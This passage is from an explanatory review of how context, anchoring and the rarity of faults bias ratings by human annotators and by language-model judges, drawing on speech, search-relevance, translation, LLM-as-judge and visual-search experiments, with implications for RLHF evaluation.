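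Lechler and Balić tested four good speech codecs, programs that compress speech and reconstruct it. When they replaced the low-quality reference item with a better one, the codecs' scores fell and the differences among three of them became clearer. Ordinary 1-to-5 ratings couldn't distinguish any codec from the one closest to it in score. Two codecs also switched order. Stablecodec scored below ESC in both the original test and a repeat with the worse item, but above ESC with the better item. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular flaws in the worse item caused the reversal, though they couldn't fully explain it.

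Testing a narrow range of quality helps listeners tell similar systems apart, but the scores then mean little outside that test. Listeners may give a 3 to the worst of 11 excellent voices in one test and to a mediocre voice in another. A narrow range can also make a small difference in quality look large. A wide range puts more systems on a common scale, but gives the best ones similar scores.

As synthetic voices improve, researchers have more reason to choose a narrow range of quality. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) report that listeners rating isolated sentences no longer distinguish current systems from human recordings, although closer comparisons of the same sentences still reveal weaknesses.

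Context also matters for models that learn from the scores. Speech researchers train networks to predict mean opinion scores, much as RLHF teams train reward models. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), teams could train on ratings from the original 187-system test and had to predict scores from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests. The organizers' baseline model was typically off by about 1.0 point on the 46-system test and 0.8 on the 23-system test. Its rank correlation with listeners' scores was 0.75 on the first and 0.61 on the second.

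The change of range can't explain the whole one-point error, because one system's score in the 46-system test fell by 1.11 points and all the others fell by less. The two best entries had typical errors below 0.3 points. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), which describes one of them, reports that training on ratings from an actual narrow-range test improves predictions.

Simply pooling ratings from many tests doesn't work, because a 4 in one test may correspond to a 3 in another. *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) describes an alternative in which researchers turn each listener's scores into preferences between pairs, as in *Pref-GUIDE*, and train predictors on those preferences. These predictors were more robust to range-equalizing bias, and their developers could combine several datasets.

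## Text annotation by people and by language models

People who label text often have written definitions of the labels, while people who rate synthetic speech have little to guide them beyond words such as "good" and "fair". A search company, for example, may ask assessors whether a web page answers a query, and tell them what counts as a full answer, a partial answer or no answer. Experiments show that context still affects the labels given by search assessors and by language models that do the same job. Definitions like these should reduce the effect, because whether a page answers a query doesn't depend on which other pages are being assessed.

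### The first documents set a standard

In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) had 82 people judge documents for three search topics, with 48 documents per topic and four levels of relevance. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the participant's group. The other 28 were the same for everyone.

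People who started with documents of low relevance gave the later, common set higher ratings than people who started with documents of medium or high relevance, so the contrast effect carried over. It probably weakened, since Scholer and colleagues concluded that people recalibrate their idea of relevance as they see more varied documents. The low group differed from both others, which fits Bravo and Kravitz's finding that poor examples have more influence than good ones. But no group judged the common documents first, so the experiment can't show what the ratings would have been without any context.

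The context also depends on how software selects documents for people to label. It can pick documents at random, those it rates most likely to be relevant (relevance sampling), or those it classifies with the least confidence (uncertainty sampling). Cormack's *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment* reports a laboratory study in which people judged the same documents under different selection methods. They called these documents relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents came from random or uncertainty sampling, but 42% of the time when the surrounding documents came from relevance sampling. Smucker and Jethani had similarly found in a 2010 experiment that people were more likely to call a document relevant in a list with few relevant documents than in a list with many.

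RLHF teams also choose which outputs to show evaluators. Christiano and colleagues showed people the clips on which their reward models disagreed most, which is a form of uncertainty sampling. If a team switched to showing the outputs that its reward model scored highest, evaluators might become less likely to pass a given output.

Annotators sometimes suspect that the texts they have just read affect how they rate the next one. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate the subjectivity of texts from 0 to 100, and had two of them rate 250 of the texts again four months later. One of the two thought that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and so rated the next text as more objective. The two annotators' new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Context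 may explain only a small part of the inconsistency, though, because the researchers had mostly selected texts that annotators disagreed about strongly the first time.

### The last document can pull the other way

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, studied how judging one document affects the judgment of the next. For each of 400 queries from the search engine Bing, they chose a target document and two others to precede it. One group of professional assessors judged the targets alone, and two other groups judged one of the preceding documents first. Assessors labeled each document Bad, Good or Perfect, and its final label was the majority choice of three assessors.

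Assessors were more likely to label the target Good after a Good document, or Perfect after a Perfect one, than when they judged it alone (assimilation). They were less likely to label it Bad after a Bad document (contrast). The evidence is far stronger for Good documents (χ² = 80.5) than for Bad (8.9) or Perfect ones (6.8). The published p-values for the two weaker results match a test with one degree of freedom, but the test had two. The correct values are about 0.01 and 0.03, so both results remain significant.

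Shokouhi and colleagues don't think their results contradict the earlier experiment. Twenty documents can change what an assessor expects of the whole collection, while a single document has little effect on that expectation but may lead the assessor to expect the next document to be similar. Ren and colleagues' dot experiment showed the same mix of assimilation toward the previous response and contrast with the set as a whole.

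There are two other possible explanations. Labels rose after both Bad and Perfect documents, so reading any document on a topic may make assessors more generous with the next. Kravitz and Balzer warned about this pattern in ratings of lectures. The result could also reflect differences in leniency between assessors, because the researchers grouped the targets by the label that assessors had just given the preceding document. Lenient assessors would tend to give both documents high labels, even if neither document affected how they saw the other.

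Search companies also infer relevance from behavior, for example by treating 30 seconds on a page as a sign of satisfaction. In six weeks of Bing's logs, two short visits in a row (15 seconds or less) were 46% more common than they would be if visits were independent, and two long visits in a row were 16% more common. This could happen because some queries return only poor pages, so Shokouhi and colleagues compared how long people stayed on the same pages for the same queries when they clicked on them first and when they clicked on them later. The times still differed. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that the pattern comes from impatient readers, who leave every page quickly.

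### Saving extreme scores, and choosing an order

In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry asked assessors to rate 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. Assessors received the descriptions on paper, in either increasing or decreasing order of relevance. They avoided very high and very low scores at the start, perhaps to save them for later documents. When the best documents came first, assessors underrated them. Researchers call this *hedging*, and it resembles the early caution that Unkelbach and Memmert describe in examiners.

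*Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) also describes a 2004 experiment in which Huang and Wang varied the number of documents from 5 to 75. The order of the documents made no detectable difference with either 5 or 75 documents. They suspected that 75 documents had exhausted people, who then responded without much thought.

Organizers of search benchmarks disagree about the order in which assessors should see documents. Some shuffle the documents so that assessors can't guess which ones the search systems favored. Others start with the documents that many systems ranked highly, so that assessors quickly learn what a relevant document looks like. Sakai and colleagues compared the two approaches on 160 topics with about 200 documents each. They collected eight labels for every document, four from assessors who saw the documents in random order and four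 from assessors who saw the highly ranked ones first. Assessors labeled each document "highly relevant", "relevant" or "nonrelevant", and could change their labels later.

The order in which assessors saw the documents made no practical difference to their speed or their agreement with each other. But researchers use the assessors' labels to rank search systems, and rankings based on different orders could be quite different, while rankings based on the same order were more alike. When the likely best documents came first, assessors tended to favor documents that many systems had ranked highly.

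Hedging would have had the opposite effect, because those documents came first. With only three labels and the chance to revise them, assessors had little reason to save any for later. Contrast could explain the result, since the less popular documents came after a run of good ones. Alternatively, assessors may have noticed the order and expected early documents to be relevant.

Agreement between assessors is a poor test for context effects, because assessors who see documents in the same order may all shift their labels in the same direction and still agree. A much smaller comparison by Damessie and colleagues, with 240 documents, found more agreement when the documents likely to be best came first, but this could reflect a shared bias rather than better judgment.

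### Sentences from the same document

Web pages in a search pool usually have different authors, but translation annotators often score consecutive sentences from one document, all translated by the same system.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation's annual evaluation, where annotators score each sentence from 0 to 100. To catch careless annotators, the organizers damage some translations by replacing a string of words with one of the same length from elsewhere in the test material. As a result, annotators sometimes score the same undamaged sentence twice, once after the original translations of earlier sentences and once after damaged ones. The source text and the number of preceding sentences are the same both times.

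Annotators tended to score the sentence slightly lower after damaged translations. This is assimilation, the opposite of what Scholer and colleagues found with search results.

The shared document is a plausible explanation. A sentence is naturally part of the document around it, so Schwarz and Bless's inclusion/exclusion model predicts assimilation. An annotator who has just read garbled sentences also has reason to think that the system translates badly, and may give it less benefit of the doubt. That inference would be wrong here, because the organizers, not the system, had garbled the sentences.

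Some of the drop may be justified, though. Whether a translated sentence works can depend on the sentences before it. If a damaged sentence no longer mentions Maria, a reader can't tell who "she" is in the next one. Knowles and Lo cite a study of English subtitles translated into Russian, in which annotators judged sentences first alone and then in consecutive pairs. In 7% of the pairs, both sentences had seemed good alone but were wrong together. They conclude that annotators should see the surrounding document. But the result also means that a deliberately bad item that a team adds to check its annotators can affect scores for the good items around it.

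By analogy, a poor answer early in a conversation might lower an evaluator's scores for the chatbot's later answers in that conversation, while a poor answer to an unrelated prompt might raise the score the evaluator gives the next answer.

### Language models that judge in batches

Many teams now have language models label text in place of people. If a team puts several items in one prompt to save time, the model processes each one in the context of the others.

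In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted Scholer and colleagues' experiment for four models that newer ones have since superseded. They ran 20 trials for each of ten search topics, using passages that people had already rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). In each trial, they picked four or eight target passages rated 2 and placed them in two batches, after irrelevant passages in one and after passages rated 3 in the other. The model scored each batch in a single response.

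The table shows the number of topics, out of ten, in which the targets scored significantly higher after irrelevant passages than after excellent ones.

| Passages in the batch | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 context, 4 target | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 context, 8 target | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 context, 8 target | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The two GPT models showed contrast in nearly every topic. (For GPT-4o's tenth topic in the longest batches, the published averages and markings conflict on the direction.) In those batches, GPT-4o's average score for the targets was about 1.3 after excellent passages and 2.1 after irrelevant ones, a gap of roughly a quarter of the scale. If the model had stretched its scores to fit each batch, the targets would have scored 0 after excellent passages and 3 after irrelevant ones. The written definitions of the scores therefore didn't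 prevent contrast, but they may have limited it.

The direction of LLaMa2-70B's context effect changed with batch size. With four context passages and four targets, the model showed contrast in eight topics. With eight of each, it showed assimilation in five topics and contrast in only two. Chen and colleagues suggest that this resembles the pull toward the previous document that Shokouhi and colleagues found in people, but they didn't test the idea. A team therefore can't safely measure a model's context effect with one batch size and apply the same correction to another.

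Like the experiment with people, this one had no condition without context passages, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from the excellent passages and how much from the irrelevant ones. The people's ratings of 2 aren't a perfect baseline either, because those people had presumably judged the passages alongside others.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to imitate a person with a certain personality. They had another language model write ten personality prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of each of five standard traits, such as openness and neuroticism. They then tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 topics in eight setups, which differed in batch length and the relevance of the targets. The table shows in how many setups a prompt narrowed the gap between the two contexts compared with no personality prompt.

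| Personality prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low openness | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High neuroticism | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Chen, Fang and colleagues present high openness and low neuroticism as the more dependable choices, though they acknowledge that the best personality depends on the model. But the high and low versions of a trait often both helped. With Llama-3-8B, opposite levels of neuroticism reduced the gap in eight and six setups, and opposite levels of openness in seven and six. This suggests that personality may not have made the difference. Any extra text in the prompt might have had a similar effect, and the experiment included no neutral text of similar length for comparison.

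They also didn't test whether the scores became more accurate. A model that gave every passage a 2 would have no gap, but its scores would be useless.

### When the prompt contains an earlier score

When a language model scores a batch of passages, its context includes the other passages and also the scores it has already written, because it produces its response piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of an earlier score without any other items.

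Eight language models each scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was enough for acceptance. The texts were of moderate to good quality, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

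| Model | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every model, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Llama-3.1-8B. They fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, which were among the more capable models. Scores for code review fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other kinds of text.

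The title calls this anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. With anchoring, a model's score would move toward the earlier one, so an earlier score of 1.0 should lower it more than an earlier score of 3.9. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. This could happen if any failing score served only as a sign that the text wasn't good enough last time. For one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27, as expected from anchoring. All the earlier scores were failing, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise later ones.

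The shift is an error here because the earlier scores were random. A real score from a competent evaluator is evidence about the text, so giving it some weight would be sensible. Doing so is still a problem for a team that wants an independent second opinion.

Telling the model to ignore the history didn't reliably help. On the summary, GPT-4.1's average score was 0.43 points lower with the history than without it. With a warning in the prompt to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and other revision details, the drop was 0.46. The size of the earlier score then no longer affected the new score, but including an earlier score still did. With an instruction to give a step-by-step analysis before the score, the drop grew to 0.63.

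The warning worked better on a task with categories. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reclassify 219 messages that an automated system had checked for compliance with a company's rules and that people had also labeled. The model did this with or without a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict. The wrong label reduced accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was there. Step-by-step analysis didn't clearly help.

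Mistakes can therefore persist when one model checks another's work. In a separate set of 222 messages that the automated system had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it didn't see the original label and 11% when it did. A second model that sees the first one's label may agree with it too often, and the team may mistake this agreement for confirmation.

### Safety verdicts that rarely change

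Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that language models' judgments were hard to change, whereas the results above suggest that the models are easily swayed. The researchers had 13 models classify users' requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe, with and without added context. On a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models gave the same verdict both times for more than 70% of the requests.

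This study gave models explanations of slang, events or regional terms in the request as context, so it doesn't show how they respond to a run of very safe or very unsafe requests. A change in verdict also isn't always desirable, because a model that already knows a slang term should give the same answer after reading its definition. The explanations helped when the terms were new, raising the models' average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 English requests with terms or events from after July 2024. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed unsafe requests and false alarms. Irrelevant explanations did no notable harm.

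A yes-or-no verdict can also hide a shift that a score would reveal. If a model's assessment of a request moves from "clearly unsafe" to "probably unsafe", the verdict stays the same. Acceptance rates hid part of the shift in the anchoring experiment, where DeepSeek-R1's scores fell by more than Qwen2.5-7B's but its acceptance rate fell by only half as much. The stable verdicts in the safety study are therefore compatible with the large shifts in relevance scores that Chen, Liu and colleagues found.

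Alloula and colleagues propose that context matters less when a model is already confident in its judgment of an item. Models changed their verdicts about twice as often on the requests with new terms, and more often when a request contained words that are rare in training data. This is similar to the Bayesian account of human judgment, in which people rely more on context when they are less certain of their own impression. If the pattern extends to context sets, a neighboring item would affect a model's score more for a subtle or unfamiliar answer than for an obvious failure.

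### One item per prompt

A team can prevent other items from influencing a language model's judgment by giving it each item in a new prompt, so that it has no record of the previous one. People can't forget the previous item on request, and in the interviews that Radbruch and Schiprowski studied, the previous candidate's influence fell close to zero only after a night's break.

This works only if the prompt contains nothing else. A system that asks a model to evaluate successive drafts may routinely include earlier scores in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues consider leaving such details out the most direct safeguard, because neither of the instructions they tested worked consistently.

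Judging items alone also has drawbacks, because some errors only become visible in context, as with the subtitles. Knowles and Lo describe a 2021 study by Castilho in which annotators agreed most when they scored translated sentences singly and in random order. Castilho suggested that this agreement might not be a good sign, because annotators may accept an ambiguous translation when they can't see the text that would settle its meaning. A model that sees only one answer from a long conversation may score it too generously for the same reason.

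Another cost is that a model may distinguish less finely between items when it has nothing to compare them with. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate from −50 to 50 how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. They described the ratings with a curve:

$$\text{rating} = \beta\, x^{\rho}$$

Here $x$ is the amount and $\beta$ sets the overall size of the ratings. If $\rho$ is 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. If $\rho$ is near 0, every amount gets nearly the same rating. The researchers tested two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in three ways:

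| What the prompt contained | $\rho$ | Increase in rating when the amount doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16–0.20 | 12–15% |
| One amount, plus the model's earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 27–47% |
| All the amounts | 0.87–0.98 | 83–97% |

When the models rated each amount alone, even small wins often got ratings near the top of the scale. When they rated all the amounts together, the ratings were almost proportional to the money. When the prompt included earlier ratings, the results varied widely between runs of the same model. In some runs the ratings were nearly proportional to the money, and in others small and large amounts got almost the same ratings.

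Feelings about money aren't judgments of quality, and there is no reason they should be proportional to the amount. But if the pattern also holds for judgments of quality, a model that scores answers one at a time might give a 4 to both a good answer and an excellent one. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners similarly had trouble distinguishing the best voices when the test included a wide range of quality.

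Separate prompts also don't change the standard a model learned in training. In the safety study, models were about equally accurate with and without a written safety policy, presumably because the policy matched what they had already learned. When Alloula and colleagues changed the policy, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, although more than 15% should have changed under the new rules. The models followed the new rules more than twice as well when the task was to sort requests into categories "1" and "2" and the prompt didn't mention safety.

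Different models can also score the same text very differently. One topic in Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiment was the definition of "LPS laws", and people had rated all of its target passages 2. When four irrelevant passages came first, GPT-4o gave the target passages an average of 0.54 and LLaMa2-13B gave them 2.04. A team that switched from one model to the other could see scores change by more than a point on a three-point range, even if the answers stayed the same and the model judged each one alone.

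## Experiments on finding rare faults

An evaluator who checks a good model's answers for faults may read hundreds of acceptable answers between failures. If the next answer is slightly misleading, they might flag it because it stands out after so many good ones (a contrast effect), or pass it because they have stopped expecting faults (assimilation). Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs depends largely on whether people find out if their decisions were correct.

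### Sensitivity and criterion

An evaluator may miss a fault because they can't tell faulty items from good ones or because they are reluctant to say "fault". Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. It assumes that each item gives the evaluator a noisy impression of how faulty it is, so some good items look worse than some faulty ones. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the gap between the average impressions of faulty and good items, in standard deviations of the noise. The *criterion*, $c$, is the point above which the evaluator says "fault", measured from the midpoint between those two averages. The evaluator leans toward passing items when $c$ is positive and toward flagging them when it is negative.

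Researchers calculate both from the share of faulty items that a person flags ($H$, for hits) and the share of good items that the person wrongly flags ($F$, for false alarms):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

For an evaluator who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, the best criterion depends on the prevalence $p$, the share of items that are faulty:

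$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table shows the results for an evaluator with a sensitivity of 2.

| Prevalence of faults | Best criterion | Faults missed | Good items flagged | All items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 38% | 4.5% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

This evaluator can tell good items from faulty ones equally well in every row. But when 2% of items are faulty, they miss about 17 of the 20 faults in every thousand, and a model trained on their labels would learn that those 17 were acceptable. The share of items flagged also falls faster than the share that are faulty, so a team that used the 0.5% flag rate to estimate the fault rate would underestimate it by a factor of four.

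Missing more faults isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If the evaluator kept the criterion at 0, they would catch 17 of the 20 faults but also flag about 155 good items. The formula treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally costly. If a missed fault costs $k$ times as much, the best criterion becomes

$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{k\,p}$$

At 2% prevalence, the optimal decision criterion returns to 0 when a miss is $k = 49$ times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator looking for dangerous medical advice should probably accept many false alarms, while one looking for clumsy phrasing shouldn't.

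### Missing more of the rare targets

Many important searches are for rare things. Of every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In one experiment, people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, and missed a considerably larger share of them when the proportion of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%.

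*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a low prevalence of targets (1–30%) with a medium one (40–60%). At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was higher by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target was present, didn't reliably change. The criterion shifted more when the two prevalences were further apart, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

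The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

They also report that lowering prevalence can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. Someone trying only to maximize accuracy may miss even more. By the formula above, a person who misses 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, with a criterion of 0, should miss about 45% at 5% prevalence and 59% at 2%.

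### Widening the category

Levari and colleagues found the opposite. In their first study, people saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and said whether each was blue. For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, this share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, people in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed. Levari and colleagues named this *prevalence-induced concept change*. When they made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

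The effect persisted when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to answer consistently, even with $10 prizes for the five most consistent people. The prizes may have reduced it a little. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller with the instruction and prizes than with neither, but about 27% larger with the instruction alone than with neither.

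Their last study most resembles evaluating a chatbot's answers. They had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. If evaluators of a chatbot do the same, then as serious faults disappear they will report more borderline ones, and the model will seem to improve less than it has.

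Levari later argued in a 2022 paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, that range-frequency theory can account for this. Suppose the dots are numbered from 0 (most purple) to 100 (bluest), and a person calls a dot "blue" when the average of its number and the percentage of dots less blue than it is above 50. When both halves of the range are equally common, 40% of dots are less blue than dot 40, so its average is 40 and the person calls it "not blue". When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, about 75% are less blue than dot 40, so its average rises to about 58 and the person calls it "blue".

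*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that range-frequency theory can predict the size and timing of the shift, but so can criterion-setting theory, so the match with the data doesn't establish which theory is right. Range-frequency theory by itself also doesn't explain why people sometimes call *fewer* dots blue when blue dots become rare.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

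In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots. They analyzed data from 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback on every answer and 600 without. In each set, the share of dots from the blue half of the color range fell from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't.

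As an explanation, Lyu and colleagues propose that people monitor whatever information they have about their own answers. Over a thousand items, the evaluator with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 makes about 79 misses and 79 false alarms at 50% prevalence, and about 16 misses and 143 false alarms at 10%. If they see feedback, they will notice that most of their errors are now false alarms, and flag less. Without feedback, they can only notice that they now flag 23% of items instead of 50%. They may suspect that they have become too lenient and start flagging more.

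A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the category when they later did it without feedback.

Most people who evaluate AI resemble the group without feedback, because a team that already knew which answers were faulty wouldn't need to ask them. But the lack of feedback doesn't guarantee concept change. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews earlier work and finds that people who know targets are rare can show the low-prevalence effect without any feedback. It also finds that concept change is most reliable when there is no clear standard for the right answer, as with blueness. By that reasoning, evaluators who judge whether answers are condescending should be more prone to concept change than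 those who judge whether code runs.

### One session affects the next

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, studied whether these shifts last. On an app where people compete to label medical images, 803 users judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, either 20% or 50% of them showing melanoma, and gave feedback on every answer or on none. Users could do up to four blocks a day for six days, in random order, and the app didn't tell them what share of the images showed melanoma.

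With feedback, people were more reluctant to say "melanoma" at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without feedback, they were very slightly less reluctant at 20% (average criterion 0.31) than at 50% (0.34). This difference was in the direction of concept change but wasn't statistically significant.

Wolfe then compared 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

| Earlier block | Effect on the next block |
|---|---|
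| 20% melanoma, with feedback | People said "melanoma" less readily |
| 50% melanoma, with feedback | People said "melanoma" more readily |
| Either prevalence, without feedback | No clear effect |

The shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but they were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first. Unlike the contrast effect in Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviews, they also didn't measurably fade with time, even though some people waited a day or more between blocks. Wolfe suggests that feedback works more like education than adaptation.

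Feedback at 50% prevalence made people readier to say "melanoma". One likely reason is that they were too reluctant to begin with. At 50% prevalence, someone with a criterion of 0.34 makes more misses than false alarms, and feedback would show them this.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals judge whether images showed blast cells, which are abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukemia. Blast cells appeared in 50% of the images at first and then in 20%, and participants did the task once with feedback and once without. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" when blast cells were less common, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group shifted significantly without it.

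Novices who began without feedback had a criterion of 0.04 at 50% prevalence. Novices who had just finished the part with feedback, which ended at 20% prevalence, started the part without feedback at 0.89, even though half the cells were now blasts. At a sensitivity of 0.7, about what these novices had, raising the criterion from 0.04 to 0.89 increases the share of blast cells missed from 38% to 71%. The professionals who began without feedback had a criterion of 0.37, perhaps because they were used to work in which blast cells are rare.

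Teams often train evaluators on practice items with known answers, which is in effect a block of trials with feedback. If few of the practice items are faulty, evaluators may learn to pass borderline faults and keep doing so in the real work. Practice with many faults could have the opposite effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. A team that seeded known faults into its review queue would run the same risk.

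### Professional ID screeners

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people much against missing rare faults. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three experiments with data from more than 2,200 people, including bartenders, bouncers, police officers and security guards who had checked IDs for at least a year. Each person saw 100 pairs of a face and an ID card or passport, and judged whether both showed the same person. Fakes, which were well-made documents with someone else's photograph, appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs.

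People accepted more fake IDs when fakes were rare and rejected more genuine IDs when genuine ones were rare. Professionals showed both patterns about as strongly as everyone else, and feedback made the shift in criterion larger. Sensitivity was lower with 10% fakes than with 50% in all three experiments, so reluctance to say "fake" can't fully explain why people accepted more fakes when they were rare.

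The third experiment included a questionnaire about work. Among 403 professionals who currently screened IDs, neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many fakes they accepted. But those who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more of the fakes than those who didn't, although nobody had such aids in the experiment. Relying on the aids might have weakened their skills, but Weatherford and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use them, so screeners who find the task hard may also be more likely to use aids.

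### Reluctance or lack of effort?

An evaluator can also miss faults because they have stopped reading carefully. Missed faults alone can't distinguish this from a higher criterion, but false alarms can help. Suppose two evaluators both started with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0, and both now miss half the faults. Under the equal-variance signal detection model, each started with a false alarm rate of about 16%. That rate would fall to about 2% if only the criterion had changed, but rise to 50% if only sensitivity had changed.

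| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Criterion | Faults missed | Good items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| More reluctant to flag | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Less careful | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

Both evaluators miss more faults, but the reluctant one now flags far fewer good items, while the careless one only saves time.

Carelessness could look like reluctance on this test, because someone who stops searching a complex image or a long answer early misses some of the faults and also some of the harmless details that might have caused a false alarm. As Caruso and colleagues explain, a leading account of the low-prevalence effect is that when targets are rare, people both demand more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner.

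The evidence that people give up sooner when faults are rare is mixed. In the skin-lesion study, people with feedback answered 76 milliseconds faster at low prevalence than at high, which may reflect less effort or just a habit of saying "mole". In the experiment with dots and feedback, people sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue once blue dots were rare, which a higher criterion for ambiguous dots doesn't easily explain. But Weatherford and colleagues report that studies of ID checks have consistently found no evidence that people stop too early, and that giving people time to reconsider didn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also argues that early quitting doesn't explain the effect in searches of changing displays. None of these tasks involved reading, and an evaluator with a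 two-page answer has much more opportunity to skim than someone looking at a single dot.

### When the AI is usually right

The clearest evidence of reduced effort comes from an experiment on AI advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. A random subset received recommendations from an AI whose quality varied.

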